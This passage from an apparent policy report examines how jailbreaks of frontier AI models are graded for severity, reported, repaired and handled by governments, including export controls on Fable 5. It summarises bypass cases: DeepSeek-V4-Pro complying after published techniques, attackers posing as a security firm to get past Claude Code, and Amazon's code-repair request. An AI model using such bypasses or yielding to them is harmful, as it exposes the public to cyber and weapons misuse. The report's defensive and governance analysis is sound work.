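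A direct test of a severity scale would compare its grades with the harm that followed. This is difficult for bypasses because a good response prevents the harm that would show whether the grade was right. If a developer gives a bypass the top grade, fixes it the same day and nobody is hurt, the grade might have been right, or the bypass might never have been dangerous. Anthropic's examples show how to apply its scale but do not test its predictions.

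FIRST says CVSS measures severity and people should not use it to measure risk. Yet 56% of the participants Wunder and colleagues surveyed used it in their risk assessments. Officials would probably misuse a CJS grade in the same way, especially if they had no other number.

### How one model's weak safeguards lower another's grade

CJS graders measure the capability gain from a bypass against existing tools, so another company's weakly guarded model can lower the grade. The effect is strongest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

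In *Security Stress Test*, written for FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When they asked for harmful help directly, the model refused every time. With any of three bypass techniques, it complied in 98% to 100% of cases across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. The techniques took between about 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. The quickest was a bypass already published for an earlier DeepSeek model, which worked unchanged.

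The bypassed model also kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek can improve its next model but cannot repair copies people have already downloaded.

FAR.AI's own work shows how readily available such a model is. Timm and colleagues used a bypassed DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their leaderboard and to produce the sample answers from which they built their marking criteria. An answer from Grok could therefore count as a successful bypass on the leaderboard even if it contained only material that DeepSeek's model had already supplied. The capability gain from such an answer might be 0 on the CJS scale.

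How fast grades fall depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. If that gap held, a bypass that exposed an ability unique to the best model might lose most of its capability gain in less than a year. This is a rough guide, because CAISI's estimate covers a range of benchmarks and the gap in hacking skill could be larger or smaller.

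#### Should a bypassed model count as an existing tool?

Anthropic's draft does not specify whether the baseline includes what other models do only after a bypass. If it doesn't, DeepSeek-V4-Pro adds nothing to the baseline for the requests that Struppek and colleagues tested, because it refused them all when asked directly. If the baseline also includes what models do after a well-known bypass, it covers nearly everything that model can do. Anthropic's comparison in June doesn't settle the question, because the company did not publish the prompts it gave to the weaker models.

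The wider reading is more realistic, since attackers don't care whether they got a tool legitimately. But if one technique breaks five equally capable models on the same day, each developer could point to the other four and score its own capability gain as 0. All five bypasses would then be rated CJS-0, even though no attacker had access to any of those abilities the day before.

A developer could avoid this by using the tools available before the technique appeared. The draft refers only to tools available "at the time of assessment", which could be before or after the other models failed.

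#### The case for a moving baseline

Supporters of the rule can argue that a bypass does no additional harm if it gives attackers only what they already have. FAR.AI makes the related point that an attacker refused by one model is likely to try several others, so the safety of the whole market depends heavily on its weakest capable models. Fixing a better-protected model may therefore achieve little.

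A fixed baseline would also become less useful over time. In cybersecurity, skills that only experts had a few years ago are now ordinary, and graders who ignored this would give high grades to more and more harmless findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability considered advanced today may become common defensive practice. Defenders also benefit, because they can use the same tools to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

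Competition between developers is another reason for the rule. In its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Forum warns that a static baseline could hold back careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards, though it accepts that static baselines are clearer and more consistent.

#### The case against it

The same Forum report warns that a moving baseline may allow risk to rise gradually, which it calls "risk creep". Suppose five models come out one after another, each with weak safeguards and each one step more useful to attackers than the last. A bypass of each new model scores a capability gain of only 1, because the previous model is already in the baseline. After five releases, attackers have gained five steps, but no grader has recorded a gain of more than one, and each developer can truthfully say that its own failure added little.

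The rule also weakens developers' incentive to fix bypasses. When a rival releases a poorly protected model, a careful developer's unfixed bypasses get lower severity scores. If the developer then puts less effort into fixing them, its own model becomes part of the baseline that the next developer uses.

A second source probably also adds some harm. FAR.AI points out that an attacker who has to try several models might give up or attract security staff's attention. Each additional weak model shortens that search. A second source also makes attackers less dependent on the first, which matters when the first is a hosted model that its developer can still repair. Grok 4.3 had ten universal bypasses for biological misuse in the expert-designed set, and Grok 4.5 had none. If graders had treated the older model as an existing tool, they would have needed to raise other models' grades after its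 developer withdrew it, but Anthropic's draft doesn't require anyone to check for such changes.

The moving baseline works for deciding whether one repair would reduce harm today, but it cannot show whether the total danger is growing. To measure that, graders would also need to score bypasses against a baseline from a fixed date. In 2025, the Forum described the choice between static and moving baselines as an open question. The headline of Ferreira's article on its November proposal does not specify the baseline.

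### Does the scale work for biological or chemical misuse?

Anthropic wrote the CJS draft for cybersecurity, and some of its axes transfer to other kinds of misuse better than others. Discoverability would need little change, since a prompt on any subject can become public. In the ease of weaponization axis, the part about skill with language models also transfers well, but the rest would need rewriting, because a working cyberattack may require only a computer, while a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

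Capability gain means the same thing in biology but is much harder to measure. A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but nobody can safely build a pathogen to check whether a model's instructions were correct. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that cyber threats are emerging faster partly because AI development rewards skills that are easy to check. It also notes that safe tests cannot fully reproduce advanced laboratories, and recommends disclosing such limits instead of presenting a score as a complete measure of real-world risk.

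Breadth scores could be seriously misleading in biology. A cyber technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 for breadth, which is usually reasonable because a single flaw affects a limited set of systems and can be patched. A technique that helped with only one highly transmissible virus would also score 0, even though the virus could spread worldwide. Graders could raise the final level at their discretion, but a scale for biology should not need an exception for one of its central cases.

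The draft gives more weight to helping experts than to helping beginners. This is especially questionable in biology, where a model that guided beginners through work that now takes years of training would let more people attempt an attack.

The argument for a moving baseline is also weaker for biological risks. When a cyber capability becomes common, defenders can use it to find and repair flaws, but wide access to dangerous biological instructions gives public health agencies no comparable way to protect people. One more source of those instructions may still add little harm, but the total danger does not shrink as it can when everyone updates a vulnerable program.

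FAR.AI's results suggest that expert agreement on even basic judgements varies by subject. Two outside experts rated each of the more technical requests for how feasible it was and how clearly it served misuse. They agreed well on biology, radiological and nuclear threats, and cyber, but less on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures often have industrial or educational uses. A severity scale for chemistry would therefore have a dual-use problem much like the one in cybersecurity.

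Automated grading also worked less well in biology than in cyber. FAR.AI's system missed 33% of the successful biological bypasses that human labellers identified, compared with 11.4% in cyber. A scheme that relied on this system would therefore undercount biological bypasses more than cyber ones.

Of the schemes described here, JEF includes chemical and biological tests, and FAR.AI and Gray Swan measure resistance to bypasses in both fields, but none of them provides a severity scale based on capability gain. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

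## What should happen once a bypass has been graded?

On 30 June, Anthropic said its framework would cover both how severe a bypass is and how developers should respond to it. Anthropic's July draft explains how to assign a severity level but sets no deadline or required action for any level. The best-documented response to a bypass is still Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June, before the severity scale was public.

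### The steps from report to closure

The table shows what Anthropic has said about each step for cyber bypasses.

| Step | What Anthropic has said it will do | What it has left open |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Accept reports through HackerOne and monitor key channels around the clock | How soon someone will reply |
| Confirmation | Investigate significant bypasses "quickly" | A time limit, and what counts as confirmed |
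| Grading | Use the severity framework to calibrate its response | Whether the researcher sees the scores or can appeal |
| First mitigation | Start immediately for the most severe class, once it has confirmed the severity | Any deadline for lower levels |
| Repair | Keep updating its classifiers | Deadlines, and how many extra false alarms are acceptable |
| Retesting | Share new safeguards with the government for independent tests | What result is good enough |
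| Notice to government | Notify officials of significant bypasses | What counts as significant, and how soon it will notify them |
| Disclosure | Agree on timing with the researcher | The latest date for publication |

The promise of immediate action covers very few cases. In Anthropic's example, attackers are already devastating power grids or banking systems, so any response is late. A fast response might do more good for a CJS-3 bypass that criminals have just started to share, but Anthropic has set no time limit for that level.

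Anthropic's promise to act also applies only "upon confirmation of severity", and it has not said how long confirmation may take. Developers need to check reports first. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one claim that the company rejected, and a developer that tightened its classifiers after every such claim would block a lot of harmless work. But attackers can use a genuine bypass while the developer is still checking it. A developer could reduce this risk by taking simple, reversible steps before it finishes grading, such as suspending the accounts involved or temporarily sending more requests to a weaker model.

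CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) lists stronger measures for the US government to consider, including patching the particular bypass, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their own security, which is the most practical option for an open-weight model because its developer can't repair it. CNAS says higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response, but does not specify which measures suit which level of risk.

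If developers adopt deadlines, they should probably set separate ones for the first mitigation and the repair. Fable 5's repair took more than two weeks, and a single deadline long enough to allow for that would be far too long for containing a dangerous bypass. A single deadline of a few hours would encourage developers to rush out poor repairs.

### How Anthropic repaired Fable 5

Before announcing the repair on 30 June, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. Both models were offline for most of this time, so Anthropic did not need a temporary fix. The case therefore provides little evidence of how quickly the company could contain a serious bypass while customers were still using the model.

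The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may provide some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can automate their attempts. If 1% of attempts got through and produced useful information, a few hundred attempts would probably be enough.

Anthropic's announcement does not specify how many attempts Anthropic tested or whether they included reworded requests. A test of one wording would provide little evidence of how the classifier handles others. Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour in the report, which suggests broader coverage, but the 99% figure applies only to "the specific technique". CNAS recommends that government testers also reproduce variants of an attack and try them on other companies' models. These tests would also independently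 measure capability gain.

Anthropic reports that CAISI praised both the old and the new safeguards. This praise is weak evidence that the repair worked, because Amazon's researchers had already bypassed the old safeguards. Block rates for both versions would show how much the repair changed, but the announcement gives only one figure, 99% for the new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) relies on Anthropic for both that figure and CAISI's opinion.

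Fable 5 held up in the late-July tests reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. FAR.AI used combinations of common bypass techniques in those tests, so the result does not show whether variants of Amazon's request still worked.

### What the repair cost users

The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not published the size of the increase. Some increase was likely, because the technique used a request that programmers make all the time.

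When misuse is rare, a stricter classifier that raises the false alarm rate even slightly affects far more honest users than attackers. Suppose a model receives a million coding requests a day, of which 100 are attempts at misuse. A stricter classifier catches 99 of those attempts instead of 90, but it also blocks 2% of harmless requests instead of 1%. Each day, it stops nine more attempts at misuse and about 10,000 more harmless requests.

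The extra false alarms may be justified if the nine attempts would have produced new ransomware, but not if the attackers could have got the same help from a free tool. If Amazon's finding is CJS-0, as Anthropic's evidence suggests, the repair added false alarms with little or no security benefit, although it did help get the model back on the market.

Another reason to doubt the repair's benefit is that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's tests, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Someone who tried Amazon's technique on the same code might still learn about the flaws, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards blocked the request. The repair would be much more valuable if the technique also worked on flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

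Developers can reduce false alarms by rewriting a classifier's rules and retraining it, rather than simply making it more lenient. When Anthropic later loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, it first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules for what the classifier blocks and allows. It described benign uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback. It then used the rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful content and dual-use research.

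That work took several weeks, which would be too slow as a first response to a serious bypass. A developer could start with a broad block and narrow it later, closing the case only when false alarms have fallen again. Anthropic has promised to keep refining its cyber classifier but hasn't set a target for false alarms or a date for reaching one.

### Has any real bypass received a level?

No real bypass appears to have received a public CJS level by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot check whether developers respond faster to higher levels.

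The published ratings are for Anthropic's own illustrative examples. In one, IT Brief New Zealand reports, the company rated a publicly shared prompt CJS-4 because it disabled safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Anthropic has made only general statements about real bypasses. On 30 June it described all the bypasses reported for Fable 5 by then as minor, and in September it said it had found no critical one. It did not give axis scores for a particular finding in either statement.

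The incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September do not fill the gap because they are cases of misalignment, in which a model itself behaves in ways its developer did not intend (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI also introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The Frontier Model Forum's proposed rating system has had little time to produce examples, since Ferreira reported it only on 10 November.

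A published case would be most useful if it included the scores on all four axes and the dates of the report, the first mitigation, and the repair. Readers could then judge both the grade and the speed of the response.

### Where researchers can report a bypass

Outside researchers have few ways to report a bypass, and the terms vary widely. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) reviews the options for the online publication AI Frontiers. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety training programme, and has reported bypasses to developers.

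The table combines their findings with the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Two of the three programmes require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids participants from sharing what they learn.

| Programme | What it covers | Who can submit | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber bypasses of Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA or payment | Their findings, once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
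| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal bypasses that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA, for up to $35,000 | Only that the programme exists and that they took part, unless Anthropic consents |
| OpenAI's bounty | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign an NDA | Nothing about their findings, unless OpenAI consents |

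Anthropic gives participants in its biology bounty free access to a version of its latest model with the same classifiers for testing. It accepts applications and reports all year. But it pays only for universal bypasses and uses its own criteria to decide whether a finding qualifies. A researcher who found a way to get detailed instructions for one dangerous virus might not qualify, even if the instructions were accurate.

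The open cyber programme gives researchers better terms and lets them report the same bypass to other affected companies as well. But it covers only one field, and at launch it covered only one model. Anthropic has not said which submission channels its round-the-clock team monitors.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, exclude bypasses from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and relies on feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track what happens next. Google also has a separate legal form, but warns users that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither option lets a researcher explain how they got an answer, which Google would need to know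 to block that technique.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's reason because some methods can block a whole class of bypasses from only a few examples. The Fable 5 repair partly supports each side. Anthropic blocked a specific technique within weeks, but reducing the resulting false alarms takes longer. Even if every repair took a year, knowing about a bypass would still help Google monitor for attempts to use it.

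SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal bypass and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was automated.

### The case for more disclosure

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the current arrangements leave researchers with two bad choices, signing an NDA that may never expire or posting the technique on X, where criminals can read it before the developer has blocked it. Researchers also take a legal risk, because testing for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. The legal protection companies offer to good-faith security researchers may not apply when the companies' security programmes exclude bypasses.

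When a technique works on several companies' models, the NDAs may prevent a researcher who has reported it to one developer from warning the others. Longpre and Appel (2025) had already noted in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers either don't report AI flaws or tell only one of the affected developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that developers may ignore reports because they fear liability. A record of known risks could later help someone prove negligence in court. But the two authors do not show that any company ignored a report for that reason, and SpaceXAI's silence could equally be due to a badly staffed inbox.

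They want developers to make several changes right away:

- NDAs should cover exact prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period.
- Researchers should always be free to inform governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their grading rubrics and let independent experts hear appeals. Senior leaders should have to approve any decision to overrule those experts, and the company should include such cases in published statistics.
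- Reporting programmes should run all year and cover both cyber and weapons-related bypasses.

They propose an independent clearinghouse for the longer term. It would accept reports, grade them against a common standard and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers would keep the details secret for a limited period, then receive public credit and a bounty from a fund that the developers pay into. The clearinghouse would also publish how many bypasses each model had, how severe they were and how long the repairs took, which would put pressure on slow developers without revealing any prompts.

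Others have proposed similar bodies. Longpre and Appel recommended a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standardised flaw reports to everyone affected. CNAS proposed giving much of this work to CAISI and the NSA, which would also authorise public disclosure. Those agencies have the expertise and security clearances, but after the events of June, developers might worry that a report sent for grading could lead to an export control order. Researchers might prefer a body independent of both the government and the companies.

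Part of the necessary infrastructure already exists. In July, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The project is at an early stage and can achieve little unless developers respond to the reports it passes on.

### Why developers want confidentiality

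Developers have a good reason to keep a bypass secret until they have fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to get around AI safeguards. The dispute is mostly about what should stay secret after the fix, and for how long.

Anthropic bars participants in its biology programme from disclosing bypasses without its consent, even after they are resolved. Participants must also keep the test questions, classifier details and information about the models secret. On the programme's page, Anthropic explains only that the agreement protects the programme's confidentiality, but some of these terms might be necessary. The test questions concern harmful biology, and Anthropic would have to replace them if they became public. Attackers could use details of the classifiers to plan around them.

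Some resolved bypasses may also be worth keeping secret. A repair makes a bypass less likely to work but may not stop every variant, and the original prompt may still work on other companies' models. The bypass of an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, which shows that a published technique can remain useful after a new model is released.

These reasons justify withholding prompts more than they justify withholding the fact that a bypass existed, how severe it was or how long it took to fix. They also do not explain why a researcher should be barred from privately warning another affected developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs go beyond sensible handling of the risk and do more to protect developers' reputations.

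Their proposed compromise, a general description without the exact prompts, would work for many elaborate techniques but fail for some simple ones. Anyone who learns that Amazon's researchers asked the model to repair code instead of reviewing it for flaws has learned the whole technique. For a dangerous bypass that simple, a developer might reasonably publish only the severity level and the dates.

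The outside pressure that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite probably helped make Anthropic's cyber programme more open than its biology one, but the risks also differ. Security teams can use published information about cyberattacks to repair their systems, while public health agencies would have much less use for a prompt that produces instructions for making a pathogen. Stricter secrecy in biology is therefore reasonable, but it need not be permanent or cover every detail.

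### What software disclosure can and cannot offer

In coordinated disclosure of software flaws, a researcher tells the vendor privately and waits for a limited period, traditionally a few months, before publishing. During that time the researcher can still inform other affected parties. CERT/CC helps vendors coordinate repairs and publishes advisories once the repairs are available, and no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

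The fixed period gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and a strong reason to finish. An NDA with no end date also gives the vendor time, but it removes much of the pressure. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later reviewed Amazon's paper on Fable 5, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Her criticism applies to software companies too, because more of them now attach NDAs to their bounties, a practice that many security researchers already disliked when AI developers copied it.

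Anthropic also follows disclosure rules when its models find flaws in other organisations' software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out principles for handling these flaws and takes existing industry practice into account. The document generally does not apply to flaws that outside researchers report to Anthropic, which are covered by a separate policy.

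A fixed period would need some changes to work for bypasses. Software customers often have to install a patch themselves, so they need to know that a flaw exists. Customers of a hosted model get a new classifier automatically, which makes public notice less urgent and could allow a shorter period for repairs. But a prompt is still unsafe to publish after the period ends if variants of it still work or if it also works on an open-weight model that nobody can repair.

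Developers could meet both concerns by setting a firm date for a public summary and deciding separately whether to release the prompt. In the summary, they would disclose the bypass's existence, its severity, the models it affected and whether the repair worked when retested. If the bypass remained dangerous, they could keep the prompt secret for longer, with an independent body regularly reviewing that decision.

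## What powers and promises stand behind government involvement?

The US government can stop a company from offering a model to foreigners, and state and EU laws make developers report certain serious incidents. No legislature wrote these rules mainly for safeguard bypasses. How developers respond to a bypass, including whether they tell officials, depends mostly on promises they made, some under threat.

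### The power behind the June order

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. It usually does this through published rules, but it can also impose a licence requirement privately and immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The June letter to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals everywhere, which was unprecedented. It also threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

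Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal provisions the letter cited. One concerns military intelligence users in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter applied equally to a dentist in Canada and an intelligence officer in China, and it did not explain what military intelligence work the models would make possible.

The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets out for such controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review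 and that the rules did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Neither provision concerns bypasses, so Amazon's finding mattered legally only as evidence that foreign militaries might obtain dangerous capabilities. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he similarly cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Commerce could therefore impose and lift the controls without stating how severe the bypass was.

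### Why export law fits an online model badly

Export law assumes that something moves from one country to another. Fable 5 stays on servers while people use it over the internet. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that only access to a capability crosses the border. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might treat as the export.

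| Possible export | Does an ordinary foreign user receive it? | How well the law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it up | No | Well, but a control would reach only foreign staff who work with the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Only if the safeguards fail | Arguably, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks |
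| Any use of the running model | Yes | Doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of US software |

The letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular kinds of answers, so Commerce needed the argument about access, the weakest of the three. In January, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access.

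It is also unclear whether the law applies to foreigners inside the US. Giving them controlled technology counts as an export only if the company "releases" it to them, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. But Harvard Law Review notes that the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the controlled source code from it.

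A bypass is most relevant to the argument that foreign users could get dangerous answers. That argument justifies a ban on all foreign access only if the safeguards are inadequate, because working safeguards block such answers. A reliable severity grade would be useful evidence of whether the safeguards are adequate.

Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible, while the Harvard Law Review calls it novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in federal court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

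### The terms of the withdrawal

As the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June lets Commerce restore the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change". Anthropic could therefore lose permission to offer its models abroad even if it keeps every commitment.

The letter contains no criteria for restoring the controls and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal for Anthropic. It also does nothing for customers, who lost access in June without warning. The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed.

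One of the commitments was to report malicious activity, which is different from reporting bypasses. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have to tell the government if a criminal used a bypass to attack a bank, but not if a researcher found the same bypass and reported it privately, even though it might be just as dangerous.

### Should governments use export controls this way?

The main argument for using these powers is speed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a broad suspension as the cautious choice when a bypass might give foreigners access to dangerous cyber capabilities. Officials can stop access first and settle the technical dispute later, but they cannot undo an attack. Just Security adds that Commerce may have no other option unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI.

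Critics object that the June order removed one supplier of a capability that others still offered. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) notes that the order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested that model on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. This result partly supports Cody's argument, but Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview had succeeded more often, so officials had some reason to treat Mythos-class models differently.

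Cody also compares the order to the US government's failed attempt to control strong encryption in the 1990s, and to a 2013 international agreement on intrusion software so vague that it covered legitimate security testing. The encryption comparison works better for open-weight models than for Fable 5, because nobody could recall published mathematics, whereas Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours.

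Even a lawful ban on foreign users would depend on knowing which users are foreign. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations. According to Cody, the attackers got past the safeguards by posing as a defensive security firm doing authorised tests. Such a group would probably lie about its nationality too.

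Using the power this way also causes problems abroad. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undercuts global safety. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers described the US government's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI.

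An emergency power to withdraw a model is defensible when a bypass gives attackers a substantially new capability and the developer cannot contain it quickly. In June, the government did not publicly show that either condition was met. The House members had asked what criteria would restore access, who would decide, and whether models that remained on sale had the same capability. Publishing the answers would have made the order much easier to judge.

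### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the export controls, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It concerns the cyber capabilities of advanced models and does not mention bypasses or jailbreaks.

The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring what models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also required agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

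The other part told the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, working with the NSA, other agencies, and companies that volunteer. Its job is to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones it finds, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. If someone used a bypass to get Fable 5 to find a flaw in hospital software, the clearinghouse could help get that software patched, but its description doesn't cover repairing Fable 5's safeguards. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed would instead handle the bypasses themselves.

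The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. This limits officials only when they act under that section, so Commerce could still use its separate export powers. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government in court.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's alert, called the arrangement "voluntary in form" and described substantial government machinery behind it. Kessler was more explicit about the pressure when he testified in July. When a congressman questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global.

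OpenAI had already limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal", but the company complied without a public order. Once the government has withdrawn one company's models, a request to another carries an implied threat.

### The framework that nobody outside can read

The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). Companies reviewed the framework with officials the next day, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

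*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, though a source said it defines neither term clearly. Developers submit models close to the version they plan to launch, and several officials from different parts of the administration review them. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed records of who uses them and limited access even for the developer's own employees.

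These accounts describe tests of a model's capabilities and do not mention bypasses. The framework might still include tests of safeguards, since a model close to launch would normally have safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which is a serious gap if the purpose is to prevent misuse. Developers cannot repair downloaded copies, so a review before release would be more valuable for these models than for hosted ones. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to volunteer for a US security review.

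Secrecy has also drawn objections from people who disagree about regulation. The non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which favours enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

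The order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold, but not the framework. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still explain who reviews models, how long reviewers have and how a developer can challenge a decision, all of which matter to developers.

### Anthropic's four commitments

Anthropic announced four commitments to the US government on the day Commerce lifted the controls.

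| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | What it means for bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Give officials expanded access before release to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards | Government testers can look for bypasses before the public gets the model |
| Information sharing | Investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, share the new safeguards for testing, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse | This is the only commitment to report bypasses |
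| Joint research | Set up dedicated teams, provide computing power and lend expertise in attacking models | Officials could use these resources to measure capability gain |
| A common bar | Work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers | The standard could include a severity scale |

The promise to report bypasses goes further than anything in the June order, but it covers only those Anthropic considers "significant". Anthropic could reasonably decide that a finding like Amazon's, which would be CJS-0 on its evidence, was not significant. Officials might then learn of it from someone else, which is roughly how the June dispute began. A commitment to report every bypass above a stated CJS level within a fixed time would be clearer. To avoid another surprise, it would also need to cover low-graded findings that another company disputes.

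It is unclear how binding the four commitments are. In its post, Anthropic presents them partly as a continuation of nearly two years of work with the government and names no penalty for breaking them. But Lutnick's letter lets Commerce restore the controls if Anthropic fails to keep "its commitments". Since the detailed terms are private, outsiders cannot tell whether that phrase includes all four. If it does, Anthropic has much stronger reasons to keep them than a company has to keep an ordinary voluntary pledge.

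Other developers have made narrower arrangements. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let CAISI test their models before release. Anthropic says the rules should eventually become law and apply equally to all frontier developers, which would also stop its competitors from avoiding the burdens it has accepted.

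### What the UK institute contributes

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model or keep one off the market, so it depends on developers' cooperation. It has staff who specialise in attacking models, and it has done more extensive work on bypasses than most governments. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch and developed the automated Boundary Point attack.

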